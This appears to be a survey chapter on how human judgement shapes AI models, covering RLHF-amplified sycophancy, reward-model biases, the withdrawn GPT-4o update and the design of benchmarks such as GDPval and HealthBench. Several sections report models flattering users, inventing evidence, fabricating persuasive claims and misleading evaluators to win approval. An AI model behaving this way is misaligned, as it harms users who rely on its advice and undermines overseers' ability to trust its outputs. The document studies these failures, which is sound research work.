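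The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer some controversial factual questions. For example, it explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model more often declined to give political opinions. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and they did not specify how the models should resolve conflicts between principles.

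For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

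Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some and deferred or rejected others, partly because of risks that participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. Changes to the Spec matter because OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. But the study did not measure whether any model behaved differently afterwards.

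In Coyne's terms, participants in both projects had some authority as representatives of the public, but the developers made the final decisions. Voters in the Anthropic project at least saw statements close to the final principles. OpenAI's participants only ranked replies, and the company did not ask them whether they agreed with the rules it had drawn from their rankings.

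## How errors and biases in human judgement pass into trained models

An annotator's occasional misclicks do little harm because they are random and mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias remains in the data. If annotators choose agreeable replies slightly more often than the replies' quality justifies, the reward model learns to favour agreement, and the chatbot can end up far more agreeable than any annotator wanted.

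### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from the same formula as direct preference optimisation: ideal RLHF training multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by a weight, e^(r/β), and rescales. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drift. For any feature of a reply, such as whether it agrees with a user's false belief,

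change in the feature's average = Cov(feature, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β),

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's replies. The feature becomes more common if replies that have it tend to have higher weights, whatever the reason. For a yes-or-no feature this simplifies to

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / average weight,

where p is the share of replies that have the feature at the start, m₁ is their average weight and m₀ is the average weight of the others.

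Suppose a user wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe with an anticoagulant, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Annotators choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 55% of the time, and nothing else distinguishes the replies. The reward model then scores agreement ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points, higher. If β is 0.1, an agreeing reply has a weight of about 7.4 relative to a correcting one, and the change is

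0.2 × 0.8 × (7.4 − 1) / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.45.

The trained model agrees 65% of the time, and halving β raises this to 93%. A starting model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7% with β at 0.1, so the training does much less damage to a model that already gets the facts right.

How often annotators choose agreement is an imperfect measure of their bias. With a large β, the average log-odds of their choices determine whether training favours agreement or correction. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the average reward favours correction. With a small β, averages matter less, and a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can make training favour agreement instead.

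Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a wrong suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and had a model write 64 replies to each question that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the number of candidate replies grew, picking the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. Optimisation would therefore have reduced sycophancy on most of these prompts. The proportions may differ for replies a chatbot would normally write, because the model was instructed to agree or to correct.

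### Length, formatting and tone

A reward model can reproduce annotators' preferences, exaggerate them, or develop preferences that annotators do not have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which of these happens with length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset.

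The reward models' preferences about lists conflicted with the human majority's in only about 13% of pairs, and the models favoured lists about as often as the majority did. In a sample of the training data, annotators chose the reply with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one reply had one. The reward models had learned a real human preference, although a list may still be the wrong way to explain something.

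For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Yet annotators had chosen the reply with jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training sample. One likely reason is that technical terms in ordinary replies often accompany real knowledge, so a reward model can use them as a sign of quality. They are misleading when someone adds the terms and nothing else. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices.

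The models in the study favoured padded answers 60.1% of the time. Careless annotation may strengthen this preference even if the annotators don't prefer long replies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of pairs. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with no swaps and 0.29 with 30% of pairs swapped. With half swapped, the labels contained no information about which reply was preferred, but the ranking of replies still followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

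There is less evidence about confident tone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people approved flawed replies that sounded assertive. But when Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with ordinary RLHF (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026), its stated confidence stayed at its starting level. Even if annotators prefer confident replies, that preference does not always pass into the trained model.

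### Whether annotators like agreement

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the flattering answer only about half the time, although sycophancy is often blamed on annotators who enjoy flattery. Reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, while AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time. The reward models' choices still differed from the human majority's on 41% of the pairs, so they were poor at predicting which flattering answers people would like.

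Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide the most detailed evidence against the simple explanation. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so they had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and score how far each reply agreed with it, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader matched human labels on about 92% of 398 test examples.

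They applied it to three preference datasets: HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply; Chatbot Arena, in which users voted on answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' five-country dataset. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one minus how often it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
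|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is right. Where agreement is more likely to be wrong, the preferences in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena often still favour it, while those in Community Alignment often disfavour it. In Chatbot Arena the gap is larger for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8), but in HH-RLHF it is smaller (2.9 against 12.5). A general human weakness for flattery would not produce such different results across datasets.

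It is less clear why Community Alignment differs. It had different annotators, prompts and instructions, and its replies came from different models. More of its pairs were also tied on agreeableness (70%, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF and 52% in Chatbot Arena). When the replies were not tied, annotators chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Smitha Milli, who helped to create Community Alignment, is one of Bhattacharjee's co-authors, so a replication by another group would be useful.

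Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, but a weak preference can have a large effect after training. In the ibuprofen example, replacing the 55% with 59% would raise the model's rate of agreement from 20% to about 90%. That case is extreme because it assumes that replies differ only in agreement and that the 59% applies to false claims. The figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is still worrying. Such a claim might come from someone who describes a quarrel and wants to hear that they behaved well.

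Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour answers that agree with the user, either out of kindness or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic models, since the rater is then the user and always shares the user's beliefs. Chatbot Arena's results would fit this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test it.

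Some sycophancy does not come from annotators. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

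The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

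The checks before release had mostly gone well. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, and if people reward flattery when rating single replies, they will also reward it when rating a new model.

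This is the clearest case of human feedback making a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, but it is weaker evidence about paid annotators. The added ratings came from users, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated their effect. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when users' ratings are good.

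### Becoming convincing without becoming correct

When annotators can't spot an error, training can reward replies that hide it. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two 7-billion-parameter models that are now obsolete. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on judgements of similar answers.

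| | Stories, Arena reward | Stories, specialised reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

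These results no longer look like good evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received none of the story text, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Arena reward, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They also found that the code cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but they did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluation.

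Wen's first author said that human judges in an earlier study had not seen whole stories either. The experiment may still fairly represent what happens when nobody supplying the reward can check the answer. A layperson judging advice about anticoagulants is in much the same position as a reward model that was never given the story.

Later experiments have found related effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also found more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for changing a listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, one model's fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six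 after 100 training steps. No sensible developer would use that reward on its own, but annotators who can't check a reply may end up rewarding something similar.

### Weakly held choices and shared working conditions

Wu tested how well annotators keep track of their own choices. Fifty people on Prolific each read 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and chose the better reply in each. For half of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice while seeing only one reply, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, this was the reply they had rejected.

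Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but was then shown the rejected reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it for "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps.

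Wu swapped the replies after people had made their choices, so the result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Many participants also seem to have remembered more than they reported. About 35% of the explanations described the reply the person had originally chosen, and 21% described the swapped one. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either. The experiment still suggests that many of these preferences are weak, and that an explanation written afterwards can be a poor guide to why someone chose a reply.

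Unreliable labels can also be hard to notice in a trained reward model. When Wu swapped 10% of the training labels at random, accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies required swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model. Errors in close comparisons did much more damage than the same number in clear ones, and annotators seem most likely to hold their choices weakly when the comparison is close.

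Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a bias that could affect many annotators at once. Annotators who spend weeks reading about abuse and self-harm, with little support, might come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If 20% of comparisons come from annotators in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such replies, the overall preference shifts by 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percentage points. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, a shift from 50% to 53% would more than triple the odds of the trained model giving a validating reply over another.

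Agreement checks could easily miss this shift, as they can miss any error that annotators share. Testing the reward model on more comparisons from the same people would miss it too. Averaging would not remove the shift, even if strain affected each annotator independently. Shared conditions also make results from a large workforce seem more precise than they are. If annotators worked in groups of 200 and their answers had a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 of them would provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

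All these figures are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no test of the hypothesis. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot replies. The planned pilot would look for unusually validating replies from three versions of an open model, but it could not show that annotators' strain had caused them. A better test would randomly assign annotators to distressing or neutral material and then have everyone compare the same replies.

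### Removing one bias without adding another

The most direct remedy is to show the reward model more examples of the fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of replies from the training data, rewrote the rejected reply to exaggerate one feature, and retrained the reward models on the new pairs. Conflict with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before retraining, the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the retraining overcorrected. Developers should therefore measure what people prefer before they remove a supposed bias.

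Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse. It subtracts β ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward for agreeing with a false belief, whenever that amount is positive. In the 55% example this is 0.1 × ln 7.4 = 0.2 points, exactly what the annotators' bias had added, so the model would still agree 20% of the time. They have not tested the correction in training. It also depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and a chatbot might learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, for example by leaving out the evidence against it.

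Suppressing one bias can also push a model toward another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with RLHF and reduced the reward according to each reply's length in tokens (words or parts of words).

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
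| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the replies, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. A likely explanation is that caveats are easy to cut. But accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the model having less room to work towards an answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not clearly change.

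Standard tests of a reward model can miss such failures because they use a fixed set of replies, while training leads the chatbot to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed replies can reliably distinguish a successful remedy from a substitution, even if the true quality of every reply is known. They also rechecked a published correction for length. It cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, but within individual questions, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter replies.

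Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve produced better replies after training or selection but did not measure enough other features, and five made replies worse in at least one setting. They recommend trying a remedy with at least two starting models, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the new replies as well as their correctness. This would catch a shift to any of those features but would miss a shift to an unmeasured one.

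Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest finding the kinds of claim that attract misplaced agreement and rebalancing the preference data before training. Adding more Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims, however, would make the problem worse, because voters favoured validation most strongly on those claims. Someone also has to decide which claims are false, which is hard when a user is describing a quarrel.

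## Building a benchmark from human judgement

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because it had no test specifically for sycophancy. Anyone who builds a test has to decide beforehand what counts as a good answer, and people make most of those decisions even when a program marks the answers.

Suppose a developer wants a benchmark of how well chatbots advise people about medicines. The work usually has seven stages:

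1. Name the quality to be measured. Knowing pharmacology and keeping patients safe are different qualities, and a chatbot could have one without the other.
2. Sample the tasks, preferably from questions that patients have really asked. A pharmacist who invents questions may make them clearer and more complete than a worried patient would.
3. Write a reference answer or a rubric for each task.
4. Have other experts review the tasks and fix or drop the faulty ones. OpenAI paid software developers to do this for an existing coding benchmark and released the tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified.
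5. Set a human baseline by giving pharmacists the same questions. A score of 60% means little until the developer knows whether pharmacists get 50% or 95%.
6. Choose a scoring rule. An average can hide a few dangerous answers, while a rule that fails a chatbot for one dangerous answer may fail every chatbot.
7. Keep some tasks private, so that they don't end up in a model's training data.

### How OpenAI chose and wrote the GDPval tasks

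GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests how well models do pieces of professional work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, they had GPT-4o classify every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks.

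GDPval covers 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include registered nurses, pharmacists and recreation workers, which is odd because people mostly do these jobs face to face. For nurses, the benchmark covers only the part of the work that produces a file.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, as GDPval does. They expect most of the early revenue from AI to come from a few fields where the strongest models are worth their price, so their benchmark covers chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading but leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored 12% on GDPx in early November 2026. GDPx is more useful to an investor who wants to follow the strongest models, while GDPval is more useful to someone interested in office work in general.

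The experts who wrote the GDPval tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each expert wrote a request based on their own work, attached any files it needed, and supplied a finished deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The experts estimated that the median task takes about four hours and the longest takes 605.

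OpenAI's models screened each task for obvious faults, such as a missing file. A general reviewer then checked it against the project's rules, someone from the task author's occupation judged whether it was realistic and feasible, and a third reviewer worked with the author on the final version. The 1,320 tasks received an average of five human reviews each, and none received fewer than three.

OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and kept the other 1,100 private. The headline scores come from the public tasks, so the private ones don't protect those scores from models that have trained on the published requests. Five tasks are also very few for judging one occupation. If a model's work on one legal task went from always losing to always winning, its score for lawyers would rise by 20 percentage points.

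### One task from brief to score

A conference poster for *GDPval* shows a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The task is to make an illustrated PDF that explains to the other concierges how to book these stays. The concierge gets two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing screenshots. The PDF has to look professional and work in print and on a screen.

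The human baseline is a PDF by an experienced professional. A model receives the brief and the two files and makes its own PDF. Graders from the same occupation see both versions without labels, judge which is better or whether they are equal, and explain why. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model produce three deliverables per task, and three graders compared each one with the professional's, which gives nine verdicts per model on each task.

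Suppose four of the nine verdicts favour the model, two are ties and three favour the expert. OpenAI's headline measure counts wins and ties together, so the model scores 6/9, or 67%, on this task. Its overall score is the average over all 220 tasks. If a tie counted as half a win, the same verdicts would give 5/9, or 56%. Under OpenAI's measure, a model exactly as good as the experts would score more than 50%. If 20% of its comparisons were ties, it would win 40% and score 60%.

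The graders judge the document itself, and nobody tests it by trying to book a stay, so the graders could easily overlook a step that is missing from both versions.

Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with a tie against a win or a loss counted as half an agreement. If there were no ties and wins and losses were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and agreement corrected for chance would be only about 0.42. Combining nine verdicts per task across 220 tasks cancels much of the random disagreement, but not a preference that most graders share. Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked first, did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A manager who cares mainly about correct figures might have preferred GPT-5.

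The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

A win rate treats all losses alike, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated roughly 3% of the losing deliverables as catastrophic, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis, and another 26% as unfit for use. They found most of the rest usable but weaker than the original expert's work. In 23% of cases, they thought the model's version was better.

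### From beating experts to beating other models

In the original results Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these figures:

| Model | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

With scores this high, comparing models with the human baseline does little to tell the best ones apart. Patwardhan and colleagues had expected this and suggested replacing the experts' work with that of increasingly strong models as the baseline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now compares models directly with one another on GDPval tasks. Its ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead normally means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

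In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points. Claude's 9-point lead over Muse Wonder Full implies graders would prefer its work 51% of the time, so the three models are effectively tied. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the reference point fixed at 1,600, would lose to Claude Opus 5.5 about 82% of the time.

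Comparing models with one another keeps the test useful as they improve, but it removes the human baseline. A rating of 1,866 doesn't show whether an employer could use the work. The grading may also have changed, because the first version of this ranking relied on an AI judge, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. OpenAI has moved away from the original measure. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Artificial Analysis's ratings but no win rate against experts, and EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

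### What a GDPval score predicts about work

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model could do a whole job. In one GDPval task, a sound technician draws a stage plan for a touring band. The brief gives each musician's equipment and even the direction in which to number the loudspeakers, but a real technician would have to get much of this information from the band.

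To test how much the detail in the briefs helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average by removing hints such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter briefs. The original GDPval tasks allow only one attempt, with no client feedback. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) promised more interactive versions.

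Savings are much smaller once somebody has to check the work. GPT-5 produced deliverables about 90 times faster than the experts, whose tasks took an average of 404 minutes. But an expert needed about 109 minutes to review a deliverable, and would have had to redo the 61% that were not good enough. The expected time per task is then

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, and the same times for generating and reviewing, the total would be about 175 minutes, or 2.3 times faster. This is a real saving, though the calculation leaves out the cost of any catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

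OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) also offers some evidence from businesses, linking larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in the use of the company's strongest models. Across 19 types of department, the correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few department types, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so chance could easily explain the result. Greater use also doesn't prove that the work got better.

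### HealthBench and its points

GDPval's graders judge a piece of work as a whole, whereas HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, breaks the judgement into written criteria. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries created it. Each of its 5,000 conversations has its own rubric. The model has to answer the user's last message, and the criteria cover things like facts to include and jargon to avoid, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

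Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. The score for a reply is

points for all the criteria it meets / total of the positive points.

A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Careful reply | Reply that adds a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of serious bleeding | 10 | Met | Met |
| Refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist | 8 | Met | Met |
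| Lists signs of bleeding | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −9 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 18/21 = 0.86 | 12/21 = 0.57 |

A reply that only recommended a dose would score −9/21, or −0.43. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, and a negative average counts as zero. Even with the penalty, the dangerous reply in the table gets more than half marks, and good replies elsewhere can offset a bad one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance on HealthBench fell by a third in the worst cases, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

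An AI model, GPT-4.1, checks the replies against the criteria. To test it, OpenAI also had physicians check some of the replies, and their judgements show how far physicians agree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether one reply met one criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same reply against the same criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

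Physicians considered the criterion met in 77% of all judgements, so two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement of nearly 78% falls to a little under 0.4. The analysis also covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians might agree more or less about the thousands of other criteria, each of which their colleagues wrote for a single conversation.

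Stable differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, so replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would not reduce disagreement much. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or left out important information, but no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain.

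Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling in the missing information could reduce disagreement, though they acknowledge that the effect is small, at about 3% of the variation. Filling it in everywhere would also make the benchmark less realistic, because Bean and colleagues found that real patients leave things out. It might be better to keep the incomplete conversations and rewrite the criteria to state what the chatbot should ask.

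### The successor for clinicians

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from conversations between physicians and a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Its 525 examples cover patient care advice, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds. For the human baseline, physicians in the relevant specialty answered the same questions with web access and no time limit.

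The physicians scored 43.7, ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models' lead is impressive, but the physicians' score is hard to interpret. Specialists with unlimited time earned less than half of the points available under rubrics written by other physicians. They may have left out things that patients need, or the rubrics may reward thoroughness that working doctors consider unnecessary. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics mostly reward replies for what they include. This helps models that write long answers. A blind comparison like GDPval's, in which physicians judge whole replies from doctors and models, would help settle the question.

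### Writing items to fool a model

Benchmarks lose their value when every good model scores close to the maximum. Adversarial collection addresses this by having people try to write items that a current model gets wrong. The best-known example is Dynabench, a website that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020. A person wrote an item, such as a film review with a sarcastic compliment, and saw the model's answer immediately, so they could learn from failed attempts which kinds of items the model already handled well. If the model was wrong, other people checked that the writer's own answer was right.

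If people write items to fool a model and developers keep only the ones that succeed, that model starts with a score near zero, however well it handles ordinary items. Picking the hardest items from an existing set has a milder effect. HealthBench Hard, for example, consists of 1,000 difficult conversations from the 5,000 in HealthBench. In 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2% on the full benchmark and 46.2% on HealthBench Hard. The older GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full benchmark and zero on HealthBench Hard.

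HealthBench Professional combines both approaches. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to expose the model's weaknesses. Hicks and colleagues also selected examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models, which made such examples about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the pool of 15,079 candidates.

The main objection is that such items don't represent ordinary use. Suppose 10% of the candidates were difficult, so that 35% of the benchmark is, and a model scores 30 on difficult examples and 70 on the others. Its benchmark score is

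0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 70 = 56,

while its average over the whole pool would be

0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 70 = 66.

If a developer knows how much more likely difficult examples were to be selected, they can correct for the oversampling, much as Farquhar and colleagues do for active learning. The adversarial examples are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how often clinicians ask such questions when they aren't trying to make the model fail.

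Adversarial items also depend on the model that people were trying to fool. If two models are equally good overall but have different weaknesses, the one that people targeted will look worse. Selecting examples that OpenAI's models did badly on probably puts those models at a disadvantage against Claude or Gemini on HealthBench Professional. It also makes the OpenAI models' lead over the physicians more convincing, since nobody selected examples that physicians found hard.

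Adversarial items are useful for finding faults. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot could harm someone taking an anticoagulant should ask pharmacists to try to get harmful answers from it. To estimate how often the chatbot gives such answers, the developer needs a random sample of real conversations. The developer should report the two results separately.

### Ranking models by public vote

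Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena or Arena, relies on the public to write the prompts and judge the replies. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better reply or a tie. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into scores that determine each model's rank.

For example, suppose a new model wins 60% of 1,000 votes against a model with a score of 1,400. On the usual scale, odds of 60 to 40 are worth

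400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4) ≈ 70 points,

so the new model gets about 1,470. The margin of error runs from roughly 1,450 to 1,490, which could cover several places in a crowded ranking. In practice each model meets many opponents, and the calculation fits all the scores together.

An important strength of this design is that people judge answers to questions they wanted to ask. New prompts also arrive constantly, so companies can't train models to memorise a fixed set. But the voters are self-selected, and nobody checks their judgement. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive a reply is to typical users rather than how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. That is too sweeping, since voters can often recognise a correct or useful answer. Still, a visitor who asks about ibuprofen may well vote for the dangerous reply,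 and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters often reward misplaced agreement.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes a different criticism, which would apply even if every voter judged well. It reports that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and could withdraw the scores they didn't want. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

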